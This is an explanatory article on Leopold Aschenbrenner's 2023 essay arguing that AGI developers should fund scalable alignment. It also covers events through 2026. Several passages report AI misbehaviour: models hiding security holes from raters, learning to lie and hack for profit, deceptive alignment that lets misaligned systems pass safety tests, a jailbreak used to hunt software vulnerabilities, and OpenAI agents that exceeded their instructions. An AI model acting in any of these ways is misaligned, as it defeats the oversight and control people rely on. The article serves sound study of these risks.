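# Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Want to win the AGI race? Solve alignment"

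## The essay and its argument

On 29 March 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner published a short essay, *Want to win the AGI race? Solve alignment*, on his blog, For Our Posterity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do. Aschenbrenner argues that anyone who wants to win the race to build it, or wants the United States to win that race against China, should invest far more in alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably do what its operator tells it to do. He expects that in many possible futures, people will refuse to let a developer release a very powerful system they do not trust, and the developer will then lose most of the benefit of building it first.

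### Setting

Aschenbrenner was about 21 when he wrote the essay and little known outside AI safety circles. According to a profile in Fortune (2025), he was born in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated as valedictorian at 19. He then did economics research at Oxford and elsewhere, as he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview (*Leopold Aschenbrenner*, 2024), and went to work for the Future Fund, a foundation that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed. The fund collapsed in November 2022 along with Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX. Some time in 2023 Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to work on alignment, though in the essay he still writes about the AI laboratories as an outsider would.

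OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, citing a leak of internal information, which he disputes. Two months later he published the series *Situational Awareness*, which made him famous, and launched a hedge fund of the same name. The fund lost most of its value in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*). By November he was exploring a relaunch, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

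The blog was a personal one, and its name echoes the preamble to the US Constitution. Its front page lists older posts on subjects as varied as America's economic dependence on China and the case against watching Netflix.

The essay came out when recent AI systems were making people nervous. In February 2023 Microsoft had added a chatbot, known as Sydney, to its search engine, Bing. In long conversations it wrote threats against users and a declaration of love to a New York Times reporter. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available to the public. In a test before the release, GPT-4 had gotten a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a captcha for it, which also made news.

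The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, then published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On the day the essay appeared, Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, counted more than 1,000 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning. The request was narrower than some of the coverage suggested. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it did not apply to other AI research or to systems already on the market.

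Aschenbrenner cites Sydney and the captcha as early signs of a public reaction that he expects to grow, but he does not mention the letter.

Aschenbrenner published a longer companion post the same day, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), in which he surveys alignment research and finds it far short of what the problem requires. He also posted both pieces on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early debate on AI risk took place. On the EA Forum, where he writes as leopold, he called the companion his "main post today". The essay on the race develops a point from a footnote to the longer post, where he says that if he ran a laboratory he would want a clear solution to alignment so that society would not stop him from deploying his AGI.

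### The terms

Aschenbrenner is mostly concerned with systems that exceed human ability, which he calls superhuman AGI. He uses "GPT-7", a hypothetical successor to GPT-4, to represent them.

Aschenbrenner uses "alignment" in a narrow sense. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an aligned AI does what its user wants, even if that is making as many paperclips as possible. He sets aside the broader sense some writers use, in which an aligned AI shares human values or acts for the good of humanity. He treats whether the user ought to want paperclips as a separate question of misuse, which he expects society to handle much as it handles badly behaved companies today. In a later post, *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, he compares alignment to the command and control of nuclear weapons.

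The main alignment method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and further training pushes the first model toward answers with high predicted ratings. Aschenbrenner thought RLHF worked well on the models of the time, and guessed that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had gone wrong because Microsoft had skipped it. But the method depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one.

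Scalable alignment is alignment that still works when human raters cannot judge a model's output. For example, GPT-7 might help run a business and propose a long series of actions and computer code, too complicated for anyone at the company to follow. A human rater would have no way to know whether the plan would break the law. Aschenbrenner worries more that GPT-7 might design its own, far more advanced successor and supply a method for keeping that successor under control. Someone would then have to judge whether the method works, and asking GPT-7 would help only if it answered honestly.

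Aschenbrenner suggests that trust in alignment could become the binding constraint in the AGI race. In economics, a binding constraint is the one requirement that limits what can be done, so that easing any other changes nothing. For example, a factory with plenty of steel but no electricity cannot raise its output by getting more steel. Deployment means releasing a system for use outside the laboratory that built it, while internal use means the laboratory uses the system itself, for instance to write code or do research.

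### Whom the essay addresses

Aschenbrenner opens by saying that he does not want "Xi Jinping Thought", the Chinese leader's official doctrine, to rule the world. He fears that the first country with AGI could gain a decisive advantage from very fast scientific and economic progress, possibly with growth above 30% a year. In a footnote, he adds that China seemed to be a few years behind, which gave the United States a healthy lead. He then turns to readers who have no interest in geopolitics but find AGI exciting and want to use it to build products or advance science.

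The essay's argument does not require its intended readers to worry about human extinction, which is unusual because Aschenbrenner did worry about it. Most writing on AI risk at the time tried to convince readers that the danger was real. Aschenbrenner gives people who may think the danger is overblown a reason to fund safety research anyway, because other people's fear will be an obstacle for them whether or not it is justified.

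It is less clear how many such readers there were. In an October 2023 comment on the EA Forum copy of the essay, a user called Agrippa asked who the intended audience was, and whether the heads of AI companies were really China hawks who could be persuaded to slow down only by talk of beating China. One plausible reader is the economist Tyler Cowen, who leaned toward pressing ahead with AI and had given Aschenbrenner a grant when Aschenbrenner was 17. Aschenbrenner soon addressed a whole post to him.

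The essay also borrows Cowen's phrase "mood affiliate", which means to pick a conclusion because it suits one's general attitude and look for arguments afterward. Aschenbrenner thinks many people form their views on AI safety this way. Some like progress and want to accelerate AI, while others find it scary and want to slow it down. Both groups treat safety and speed as a trade-off and argue about the right balance. He wants to avoid this trade-off. If a developer cannot deploy without a convincing answer on safety, then safety research is part of the work of getting to market. Within hours of the post, a forum commenter called "deep" used economists' language to describe safety work as a complement to capabilities work, which aims to make AI systems more powerful.

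In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner called the two camps "Shut it all down" and "Just go for it", and considered both untenable. He thought the proposed six-month pause would accomplish little, because laboratories would spend it preparing a larger training run, the models of the time posed no catastrophic danger, and extra months were of little use while so few people worked on alignment. He allowed that a pause might make sense later, at a more critical moment. In the meantime, he wanted a very large alignment effort and voluntary commitments by the laboratories to let outside auditors test their models before release.

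### The argument in five premises

Aschenbrenner does not number his premises, and he leaves one of them unstated. Set out in order, they are these.

1. Attention to AI risk will rise sharply as AGI nears. In Aschenbrenner's view, people who imagine AGI tend to picture the present world with one very powerful model added, and so "ignore the endogenous societal response". "Endogenous" means that the response comes out of the process itself: more capable systems cause more alarm. He expects it from the press, the public, the laboratories' own staff and boards, regulators and the national security agencies. His model for the suddenness of it is the spring of 2020, when the United States went from ignoring covid to locking down within weeks.

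2. In many possible futures, this reaction will block the deployment of a system that people do not widely believe to be safe. He asks whether anyone would be allowed to deploy a system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity. A footnote then loosens the condition: it is enough that people widely believe in such a chance. What counts for this premise is therefore trust, and the true level of risk matters only so far as it affects trust. He does not expect the reaction to be wise, and he calls it a probable "dumpster-fire". He thinks it fairly likely that even a clumsy reaction would be enough to hold up deployment.

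3. Current methods cannot supply the necessary confidence for superhuman systems. They rely on human supervision, and "If you can't detect bad behavior, you can't prevent it." He adds a second point, which is easy to miss. The laboratories' existing plans, which amount in his telling to improvising as the systems improve, might well work. But even then the safety of the result would probably stay ambiguous until very late, and a developer who can only answer "probably not" when asked whether its AGI will go haywire will not get permission to proceed.

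4. A much larger research effort could supply it. He calls the alignment of superhuman systems "doable" and refers readers to the companion post for his reasons. The main one there is that slow progress so far is almost no evidence of difficulty, because so little has gone in: an effort of that size and quality would not have produced GPT-4 either. He wants projects on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the US government program that sped up covid vaccines, and he expects leading machine learning researchers to make a large difference if they join.

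5. Winning the race requires deployment. This is the unstated premise. It shows in his closing plea that the United States should not lose to China for want of the research "practically necessary to actually deploy AGI". His wording elsewhere is looser. Under the title he writes of the binding constraint on *deploying* AGI, while a heading further down has the binding constraint on *making* it. The reasons he gives all concern deployment.

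He concludes from these premises that even a reader who only wants to win "should probably want to invest much more heavily" in scalable alignment. The first premise supports the second. The second and third together imply that trust is the limiting factor, the fourth implies that money and talent can ease it, and the fifth connects it to winning. China gives some readers their motive for wanting to win, but the argument does not depend on it, and a reader who merely wants to sell a product reaches the same conclusion.

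Aschenbrenner presents hardly any of this as certain. He writes that alignment "could well be" the binding constraint, and that people will demand confidence "in a large fraction of worlds", meaning a large share of possible futures. He concedes that society's response might be totally ineffectual. His conclusion can hold despite considerable doubt because it concerns an investment, which can be worth making against a risk that may never arise. In a footnote, he supposes that distrust is a big barrier to deployment in half of all futures, and says this would already make alignment incredibly valuable commercially.

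The argument can be written as a simple calculation, though Aschenbrenner does not do so himself. Let *p* be the probability that distrust blocks a system with no convincing alignment solution, *q* the probability that extra research produces such a solution in time, and *V* the value of deploying the system. The research is worth about *p* × *q* × *V* to the developer. If *p* is one half and *q* is one in ten, that is 5% of the value of AGI, which would be an enormous sum on his view of AGI. This figure excludes any benefit from the system actually being safe.

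### What he does not claim

Aschenbrenner takes the wish to win the AGI race as given and asks what follows from it, rather than defending racing itself. He shares that wish, at least with regard to China, and writes flatly in his reply to Cowen that the United States must beat China on AI. But the argument works the same for readers who want to win for other reasons.

Aschenbrenner expects alignment to become commercially valuable, and he wonders in a footnote whether laboratories might then keep their methods secret from one another. But he does not claim that markets alone will make AI safe. Alignment's commercial value comes largely from people outside the market, such as officials, journalists, boards and employees, who can keep a developer's product from reaching customers. Customers would not create that value themselves if they were content with a product that merely seems safe.

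Aschenbrenner does not think alignment is close to solved. He wrote that the field was "very much not on track", and he published both posts for that reason.

Aschenbrenner's estimate of existential risk from AI was moderate by the standards of people who worried about it. In a note to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, he put the risk of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at about 5% over the next 20 years, and still called that "incredibly high". The figure covers all futures, including those in which AGI does not arrive in that time. He had real doubts that it would, because his starting assumption was that AI would come to automate something like 90% of human work and leave the rest. He expected most of the danger to come from the more advanced systems that the first AGIs would go on to build. His two main reasons for not putting the number higher were that he believed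 alignment is solvable and that he placed some hope in society's response to the risk. That response includes the public alarm that he presents as an obstacle to those who want to win the AGI race.

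## Will society block AI it does not trust?

In his first two premises, Aschenbrenner predicts that people will pay far more attention to AI risk as AGI nears, and that they will then stop developers from deploying systems they do not trust. By December 2026, the first prediction had largely come true. The second had some support, but most deployment delays until then were about people misusing AI, and the most dramatic one ended in under three weeks.

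### The forecast and its comparisons

Aschenbrenner pointed out that hardly anyone had paid attention to AI six months before he wrote. By March 2023, the chatbot Sydney had reached the front page of the New York Times, and economics professors at Yale were calling for $100 billion a year for AI safety. He predicted that the reaction would be a hundred times greater as AGI approached. Science fiction had already taught people to fear rogue AI, he argued, and the press likes to attack technology companies. He also expected more alarming events than a rude chatbot, such as a demonstration of an AI system designing a bioweapon, or hackers using AI to break into banks.

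Several groups can then slow a developer down, and action by one can prompt the others to act. Bad press worries a laboratory's board, which can refuse to approve a release. Employees can object, and laboratories can adopt tests that bind them later. Security agencies may step in once they decide that the technology is a weapon. So forecasts that assume society will not change go wrong. For example, someone who asked in 2023 whether the public would accept GPT-7 needed to consider how living through GPT-5 and GPT-6 might change the public's view.

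Covid is Aschenbrenner's main evidence that attitudes can change this fast. In his reply to Tyler Cowen, he recalls Germany's health minister saying around 8 March that covid was nothing to worry about, and two days later that it was inevitable, both of which implied that there was nothing to do.

The comparison has limits. By mid-March 2020 people could see hospitals in northern Italy filling up, but they cannot see a 10% chance of a future catastrophe. Governors and mayors also had emergency powers that let them close businesses immediately.

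Aschenbrenner himself raises another objection, that the response to covid was incompetent, closer to "random flailing" than to a plan, and that the lockdowns may have done more harm than good. He agrees, but thinks a clumsy response to AI would probably still obstruct deployment. If the lockdowns are any guide, society might even be too cautious, which would make a convincing alignment solution more valuable.

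Excessive caution raises the value of an alignment solution only if the people blocking AI will accept the solution as a reason to lift the block, an assumption Aschenbrenner does not state. Lockdowns closed careful restaurants along with careless ones, and a clumsy response to AI could likewise stop a laboratory that had solved alignment along with rivals that had not. Aschenbrenner partly addresses this by asking for a solution that commands consensus, and in the reply to Cowen he compares alignment research to the vaccines that offered a way out of lockdown. Vaccines, however, had a recognized procedure for winning acceptance through clinical trials and regulatory approval.

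Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine submitting a drug with AGI's risk profile to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the FDA accepts its evidence that the drug is safe and effective, so if the agency does nothing, the drug stays off the market. The FDA does approve dangerous drugs, such as chemotherapy, for patients who stand to gain from them and agree to the risk. An AI developer would be imposing its risk on everyone, which makes the comparison stronger.

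The comparison also assumes what Aschenbrenner needs to show. AI developers in the United States face no general requirement to get approval before releasing a model, so a worried society would have to act in time to stop them. No trial could measure a 10% chance of human extinction the way a drug trial measures side effects. Experts would go on disagreeing about the figure, and much would depend on whose view prevailed.

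### What a possible block is worth

Aschenbrenner's footnote about a barrier to deployment in half of all futures is easier to judge with some purely illustrative numbers. Suppose deployment is worth 100 to a developer, but without a convincing alignment solution, distrust blocks it in 50% of futures. The expected value is then 50. A research programme that removes the block in half of those futures cuts the blocked share to 25% and raises the expected value to 75. The programme is therefore worth 25, before subtracting its cost.

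If the chance of a block is 5%, the same programme raises the expected value by 2.5, from 95 to 97.5. The last row of the table shows the developer's gain from spending the money on chips or engineers instead, if that made the system 5% more valuable.

| | Block in 50% of futures | Block in 5% of futures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value without the programme | 50 | 95 |
| Expected value with the programme | 75 | 97.5 |
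| Worth of the programme | 25 | 2.5 |
| Worth of a system that is 5% more valuable | 2.5 | 4.75 |

If the chance that society blocks an AI it does not trust is 50%, alignment research is ten times as good an investment as a better system, but if the chance is 5%, the better system is worth more. The research could still pay for itself in the second case, since 2.5% of the value of AGI might be hundreds of billions of dollars, but alignment would no longer be the main constraint.

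The result also depends on how much value a block destroys. If it only delays deployment and destroys a tenth of the value, the programme's worth at 50% falls from 25 to 2.5. A developer therefore needs to know how long blocks last as well as how often they happen.

### Attention

The forecast about attention has held up well. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago. Of those polled, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. The poll also found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

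Aschenbrenner joked in 2023 about a 2028 presidential debate on AI safety. A voter backlash against AI, data centers and Silicon Valley's political influence had already partly defined the November 2026 midterm elections, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

However, much of this opposition has little to do with alignment. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks, which alignment would not prevent. If voters restrict AI because of jobs or electricity bills,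 alignment research will not win them over, and its value in the calculation above falls.

In the same poll, slightly under half of respondents rated competition with China as highly important, far fewer than wanted human control. This result is awkward for those of Aschenbrenner's readers who mainly want to beat China.

### Who can stop a release

Public concern can block AI only when someone with authority acts on it. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that AI models could hardly program four years earlier but were by then producing most of the leading AI laboratories' code. Governments showed during Covid that they can act quickly, but their record on AI legislation is closer to the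 slowness Amodei described.

The main national agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. AI companies and President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic had already let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and the accord advocated similar steps across the industry. These steps resemble the voluntary audits Aschenbrenner proposed in 2023. He thought government might later adopt such a system if it worked and one laboratory refused to join. But a voluntary agreement gives the government no legal power to stop a release.

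Trump's administration also made its review of new models voluntary. By June 2026 an executive order had asked certain AI companies to submit their models to the government, McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. By October Trump was pushing back against calls to slow AI development because he feared China would gain an advantage, Ortutay and Sanders report.

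Even a binding law might set a high bar for intervention. For example, it might let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would nearly reverse drug approval, in which the developer has to show that the drug is safe. Aschenbrenner warned developers that "Ambiguity could be fatal to your ability to press ahead." Under such a law, ambiguity would favor the developer, because the government would lose if it could not prove the danger.

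The laboratories' own promises have also loosened in one important case. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In September, however, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up (Amodei, 2026). At the end of November he went further and proposed legislation. One option he favored was to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and CyberScoop reports that he suggested letting a federal center decide when a pause is warranted. His proposal suggests that the government does not clearly have this power already.

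### Releases held back in 2026

The government did use existing law to stop one release. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, that let people use Fable 5 to look for software vulnerabilities.

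Anthropic considered this an overreaction. It said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. The US government had helped test the safeguards before launch, in joint work that took thousands of hours.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Anthropic promised in return to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also added a classifier, a program that screens how people use the model. The classifier blocks the jailbreak "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

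This is the best single piece of evidence for Aschenbrenner's second premise. Security officials intervened suddenly, gave little explanation and were arguably too cautious. The model returned after a technical fix and political concessions. The episode also shows the weakness in his reply about clumsy responses, because if Anthropic was right about rival models, officials did not single out the least safe product.

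The Anthropic case is much weaker evidence for investing in alignment. A jailbroken model does what its user wants, and Aschenbrenner treats harmful user requests as a separate problem of misuse. Anthropic needed a better filter, which is very different from a method for supervising superhuman systems. This is true even if the developer counts as the real operator, which would make a jailbreak a failure of control.

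Two other holdups were also about misuse or security in general. Later in June the Trump administration, citing security concerns, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal. This was formally a request, but it came two weeks after the government had taken a competitor's best models offline, and OpenAI probably had that in mind. In November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for them.

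Doubts about the models' own behavior have caused delays too. On 28 September OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. The head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar." The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions. The Astra delay is the closest case in 2026 to a developer holding back a product because it was not well enough aligned.

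Anthropic made a similar decision on 30 November, when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic wanted to improve security and alignment and that no specific incident had prompted the delay. Some coverage, including CyberScoop's, describes the six weeks as a delay to the release. Anthropic had separately limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

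The laboratories made these alignment-related decisions themselves. That is consistent with Aschenbrenner's account, which includes self-regulation and pressure from staff. OpenAI also announced its delay the day before AI executives were due at the White House. Still, a company that delays its own product can end the delay when it likes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to leaving the pace of AI to executives such as Amodei, whose company was leading the race and preparing to go public.

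*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on news of the six-week pause. Investors may value trust, as Aschenbrenner would expect, or they may have thought the pause would cost the company little, and one day's share price is not enough to tell which.

The 5% chance of a holdup used in the earlier calculation now looks too low, since governments or laboratories held back frontier releases at least four times between June and November 2026. But the holdups with a known length were short, so each probably cost the developer a small part of the value of deployment. Alignment research is therefore sensible insurance for a developer, but it does not yet decide who wins the race.

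Driverless cars, which already need permits, offer a comparison. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise's claim that its cars crashed less often than human drivers did not protect it after one visible failure. The suspension applied only to Cruise, and its rival Waymo kept operating.

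### The untested case

The record since 2023 tests Aschenbrenner's forecast only where distrust of AI is mild. People can tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast and still use today's models every day. Nobody has yet tried to release a system that experts and officials widely believe has a 10% chance of destroying humanity.

A government that took a model offline within hours over a jailbreak would presumably do at least as much about a threat to human survival, if officials agreed that the threat was real. If they were divided, the system's enormous economic and military value could weigh against blocking it, as could competition from a Chinese laboratory that is perhaps close behind. Trump, for example, has expressed concern that a slowdown would help China. Congress may settle part of the question first, since the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has said that AI regulation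 will be a top priority for the new majority. A licensing law would put the burden of proof on developers, as in Aschenbrenner's comparison with drugs.

In his reply to Cowen, Aschenbrenner called many of the ways to slow AI down "one-shot", because a country can use up its lead over its rivals only once. If the United States uses up its lead on delays over jailbreaks and classifiers, it will have less time to spare when a developer wants to deploy something far more dangerous.

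## Being safe and being believed safe

A developer can deploy an AI system once enough people believe it is safe, even if they are wrong. In his third and fourth premises, Aschenbrenner tries to connect that belief to actual safety by arguing that current methods cannot justify confidence in a superhuman system, and that a much larger research effort could. Experience since 2023 supports him on current methods. It is still unclear whether more research would be enough. OpenAI hired him to do some of that research but reportedly gave his team far less computing power than it had promised.

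### Why human supervision fails

RLHF trains a model on people's ratings of its output, so it can discourage only the behavior that raters notice. Suppose a superhuman model writes 100,000 lines of code with a hidden security hole. The rater reads what she can, finds nothing wrong and approves it. Training then makes the model more likely to write similar code, including code with such holes. After many rounds, the model has learned to write code that raters approve of, which is reliably good only where raters can tell good code from bad.

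Aschenbrenner concludes that a developer could not even promise that such a model will obey the law. This makes his case easier to accept for readers who find extinction far-fetched, since no bank wants an AI that might commit fraud. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of his 2024 series, he explains why lawbreaking is a realistic worry. If a laboratory trains a model by trial and error to run a business and make money, the model may learn to lie and hack because doing so sometimes makes money. Raters would have to penalize each instance, and they would miss the clever ones.

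Aschenbrenner acknowledges that checking work is easier than doing it. A paper that takes months to write may take an expert a couple of hours to judge. AI assistants can extend human supervision further if they are honest, for instance by pointing a rater to one suspicious line in a million. He expects this to help when there is too much work to check, but much less when the rater cannot understand the ideas, as if someone who knew only Newton's physics had to check quantum mechanics.

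The laboratories largely agree with him about RLHF. OpenAI's announcement of a new research team, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), makes nearly the same argument and concludes that current alignment techniques "will not scale to superintelligence." An early form of the problem is visible in the pay of human raters. According to Aschenbrenner, it had risen by 2024 from a few dollars to about $100 an hour for the hardest questions, because only experts could still judge the answers.

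### The size of the research effort

In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers and 100,000 or more people working on machine learning. He took the first figure from another post and thought it generous. He guessed the second partly from the 30,000 people who attended one machine learning conference in 2021. At OpenAI, about 7 of some 400 employees worked on scalable alignment. He guessed 10 to 20 out of more than 1,000 at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and 20 to 30 out of somewhat more than 100 at Anthropic, where he also counted people who study the inner workings of models.

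Aschenbrenner thought OpenAI would gladly have hired more alignment researchers if more good ones had existed, and he did not accuse it of bad faith. He was at least as unhappy with the research itself, much of which he considered either too theoretical to apply to real models or certain to stop working on superhuman ones. He compared reverse-engineering neural networks to trying to make a nuclear reactor safe by doing particle physics two hours before someone switches it on.

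The number of researchers is a weaker measure of alignment effort than it was in 2023, because AI systems now do some of the work. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), nine copies of the company's model Claude did 800 hours of alignment research for about $18,000, or $22 an hour. A laboratory that wants more alignment research no longer has to wait for universities to train people. But the same systems speed up capabilities work, so cheap research labor does not by itself improve the ratio that worried Aschenbrenner.

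### Four cases

Aschenbrenner wants a solution "unambiguous enough that there is consensus that it works." In a footnote to the companion post, he imagines a case without that consensus, in which a lab reports that it has probably fixed the strange failures in its latest model, but after every earlier round of fixes the next model failed in a stranger way. Officials would then have to risk allowing an unsafe system or block one that may have been fine. People can trust or doubt a system whether or not it is aligned.

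| | People trust the system | People doubt the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned** | The developer deploys it and it does what its operators tell it to do | A safe system stays in the laboratory |
| **Misaligned** | The developer deploys a system that its operators cannot control | The block prevents harm |

Aschenbrenner writes mostly about a developer who has an aligned system but cannot convince anyone that it is aligned. A misaligned system that people trust is more dangerous. Until something goes wrong, it earns the developer as much as an aligned one would, so a developer who wants to deploy has a reason to win trust in whatever way is easiest, even if the system isn't aligned.

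How much that matters depends on how well outsiders can tell aligned systems from misaligned ones. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all superhuman systems are aligned and that a safety test passes every aligned system. If the test also passes one in ten misaligned systems, about 9% of the systems that pass are misaligned. If it passes nine in ten, about 47% are, so passing is almost no evidence of alignment. When human judges cannot follow what a model is doing, tests that rely on them will pass more misaligned systems. A developer who trains a model until it passes may make the tests even less reliable.

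### Safety that only appears

On the day the essay came out, a LessWrong user called Akash agreed with many of its individual claims but doubted that commercial incentives would motivate work on the hardest parts of alignment. Akash argued that a company needs a product that appears to do what users want, which is very different from one that actually does and continues to as it grows more powerful. For example, a company can prevent another Sydney without learning anything about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because that serves some other goal.

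Akash also pointed out that safety research is least likely to be neglected when companies have the most reason to fund it. Labs would become very good at using RLHF to remove embarrassing behavior, and the technique would then fail on stronger systems. Akash preferred to tell developers that they will need to solve some safety problems to sell their products, but that the market gives them no reason to solve others. People who worked only on the problems that blocked deployment would probably fool themselves into thinking their systems were safe.

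Akash had felt the same unease about the article *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe*, by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2023). Belfield argued that safety work had given OpenAI a competitive advantage. OpenAI had spent six months on it before releasing GPT-4, and reported that the model was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. Meta, by contrast, had withdrawn its model Galactica after three days because it made up academic papers, and in 2016 Microsoft had pulled the chatbot Tay within 16 hours, so neither company could earn anything from its model.

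Belfield was right about the models of the time. Aschenbrenner later called RLHF the key to ChatGPT's success, since a raw language model tends to answer a question with text resembling random pages from the internet. RLHF made the model useful by teaching it to follow instructions, and safer by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. But safety is also hardest to separate from the appearance of safety in chatbots like these, because ordinary people can see whether they are rude or helpful. Belfield's own account of Sydney offers some support for Akash. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations and stopping the chatbot from answering questions about itself. That dealt with the symptoms, but as Belfield noted, it was still unclear why the model had behaved so strangely.

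Another commenter defended Aschenbrenner, saying that he expected governments, the press, campaigners and perhaps industry standards, rather than customers, to make it nearly impossible to release a very powerful unaligned model, and that their tests would be harder to fool than customers. On this view, Akash and Aschenbrenner disagree mainly about how quickly governments will recognize catastrophic risk.

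I find this only half convincing. If nobody can reliably supervise a superhuman model, government inspectors cannot either, unless someone has already done the research that their tests are supposed to motivate. Inspectors can still refuse to approve a system they do not understand, but that would protect the public only where developers need approval, which in the United States they generally do not.

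The EA Forum commenter "deep" described safety work as a complement to capabilities work, but only to the extent that safety concerns, whether the developer's own or other people's, constrain what the developer can deploy. If those concerns are easy to satisfy, the developer needs only whatever satisfies them, which could be good test results and a reassuring report.

People were already using models with known flaws in 2023. As Belfield noted, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 still made things up and that users could sometimes trick it into producing harmful content, but released it anyway. This may have been reasonable for a model that posed no catastrophic danger, but it means that customers and regulators accepted much less than the unambiguous solution Aschenbrenner thought they would demand of a superhuman system.

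### The Superalignment team

About three months after the essay, OpenAI appeared to take Aschenbrenner's advice. On 5 July 2023 it announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problem and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date. The announcement lists Aschenbrenner as a contributor. A footnote includes a version of his demand for consensus, under which OpenAI would count the problem as solved only when the evidence convinced the machine learning and safety community.

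The team planned to build an AI roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then run it at great scale to align more capable systems. In March Aschenbrenner had called this general approach the closest thing to a plausible plan but an embarrassing first choice, and said it "should be Plan B or Plan E." By 2024 he had largely come around to it and described it as the default way to muddle through.

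The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the remaining team of about 25 people and moved them to other work. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it had never received anything close to 20%, and that managers had routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One of them said that OpenAI had never explained the promise, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the end.

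Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. Most of the sources thought the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Office politics may therefore explain part of the shortage, although one source said the team had been short of chips from the start.

Even so, this is fairly strong evidence against the idea that a lab racing to build AGI will invest in scalable alignment out of self-interest. OpenAI had publicly accepted the argument and hired its author. But in 2024 it could release products without knowing how to align superintelligence, so the research used resources that year and would benefit the business only later. After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, stressed rigorous testing of the models then in development, which is the kind of safety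 work Akash had expected companies to favor.

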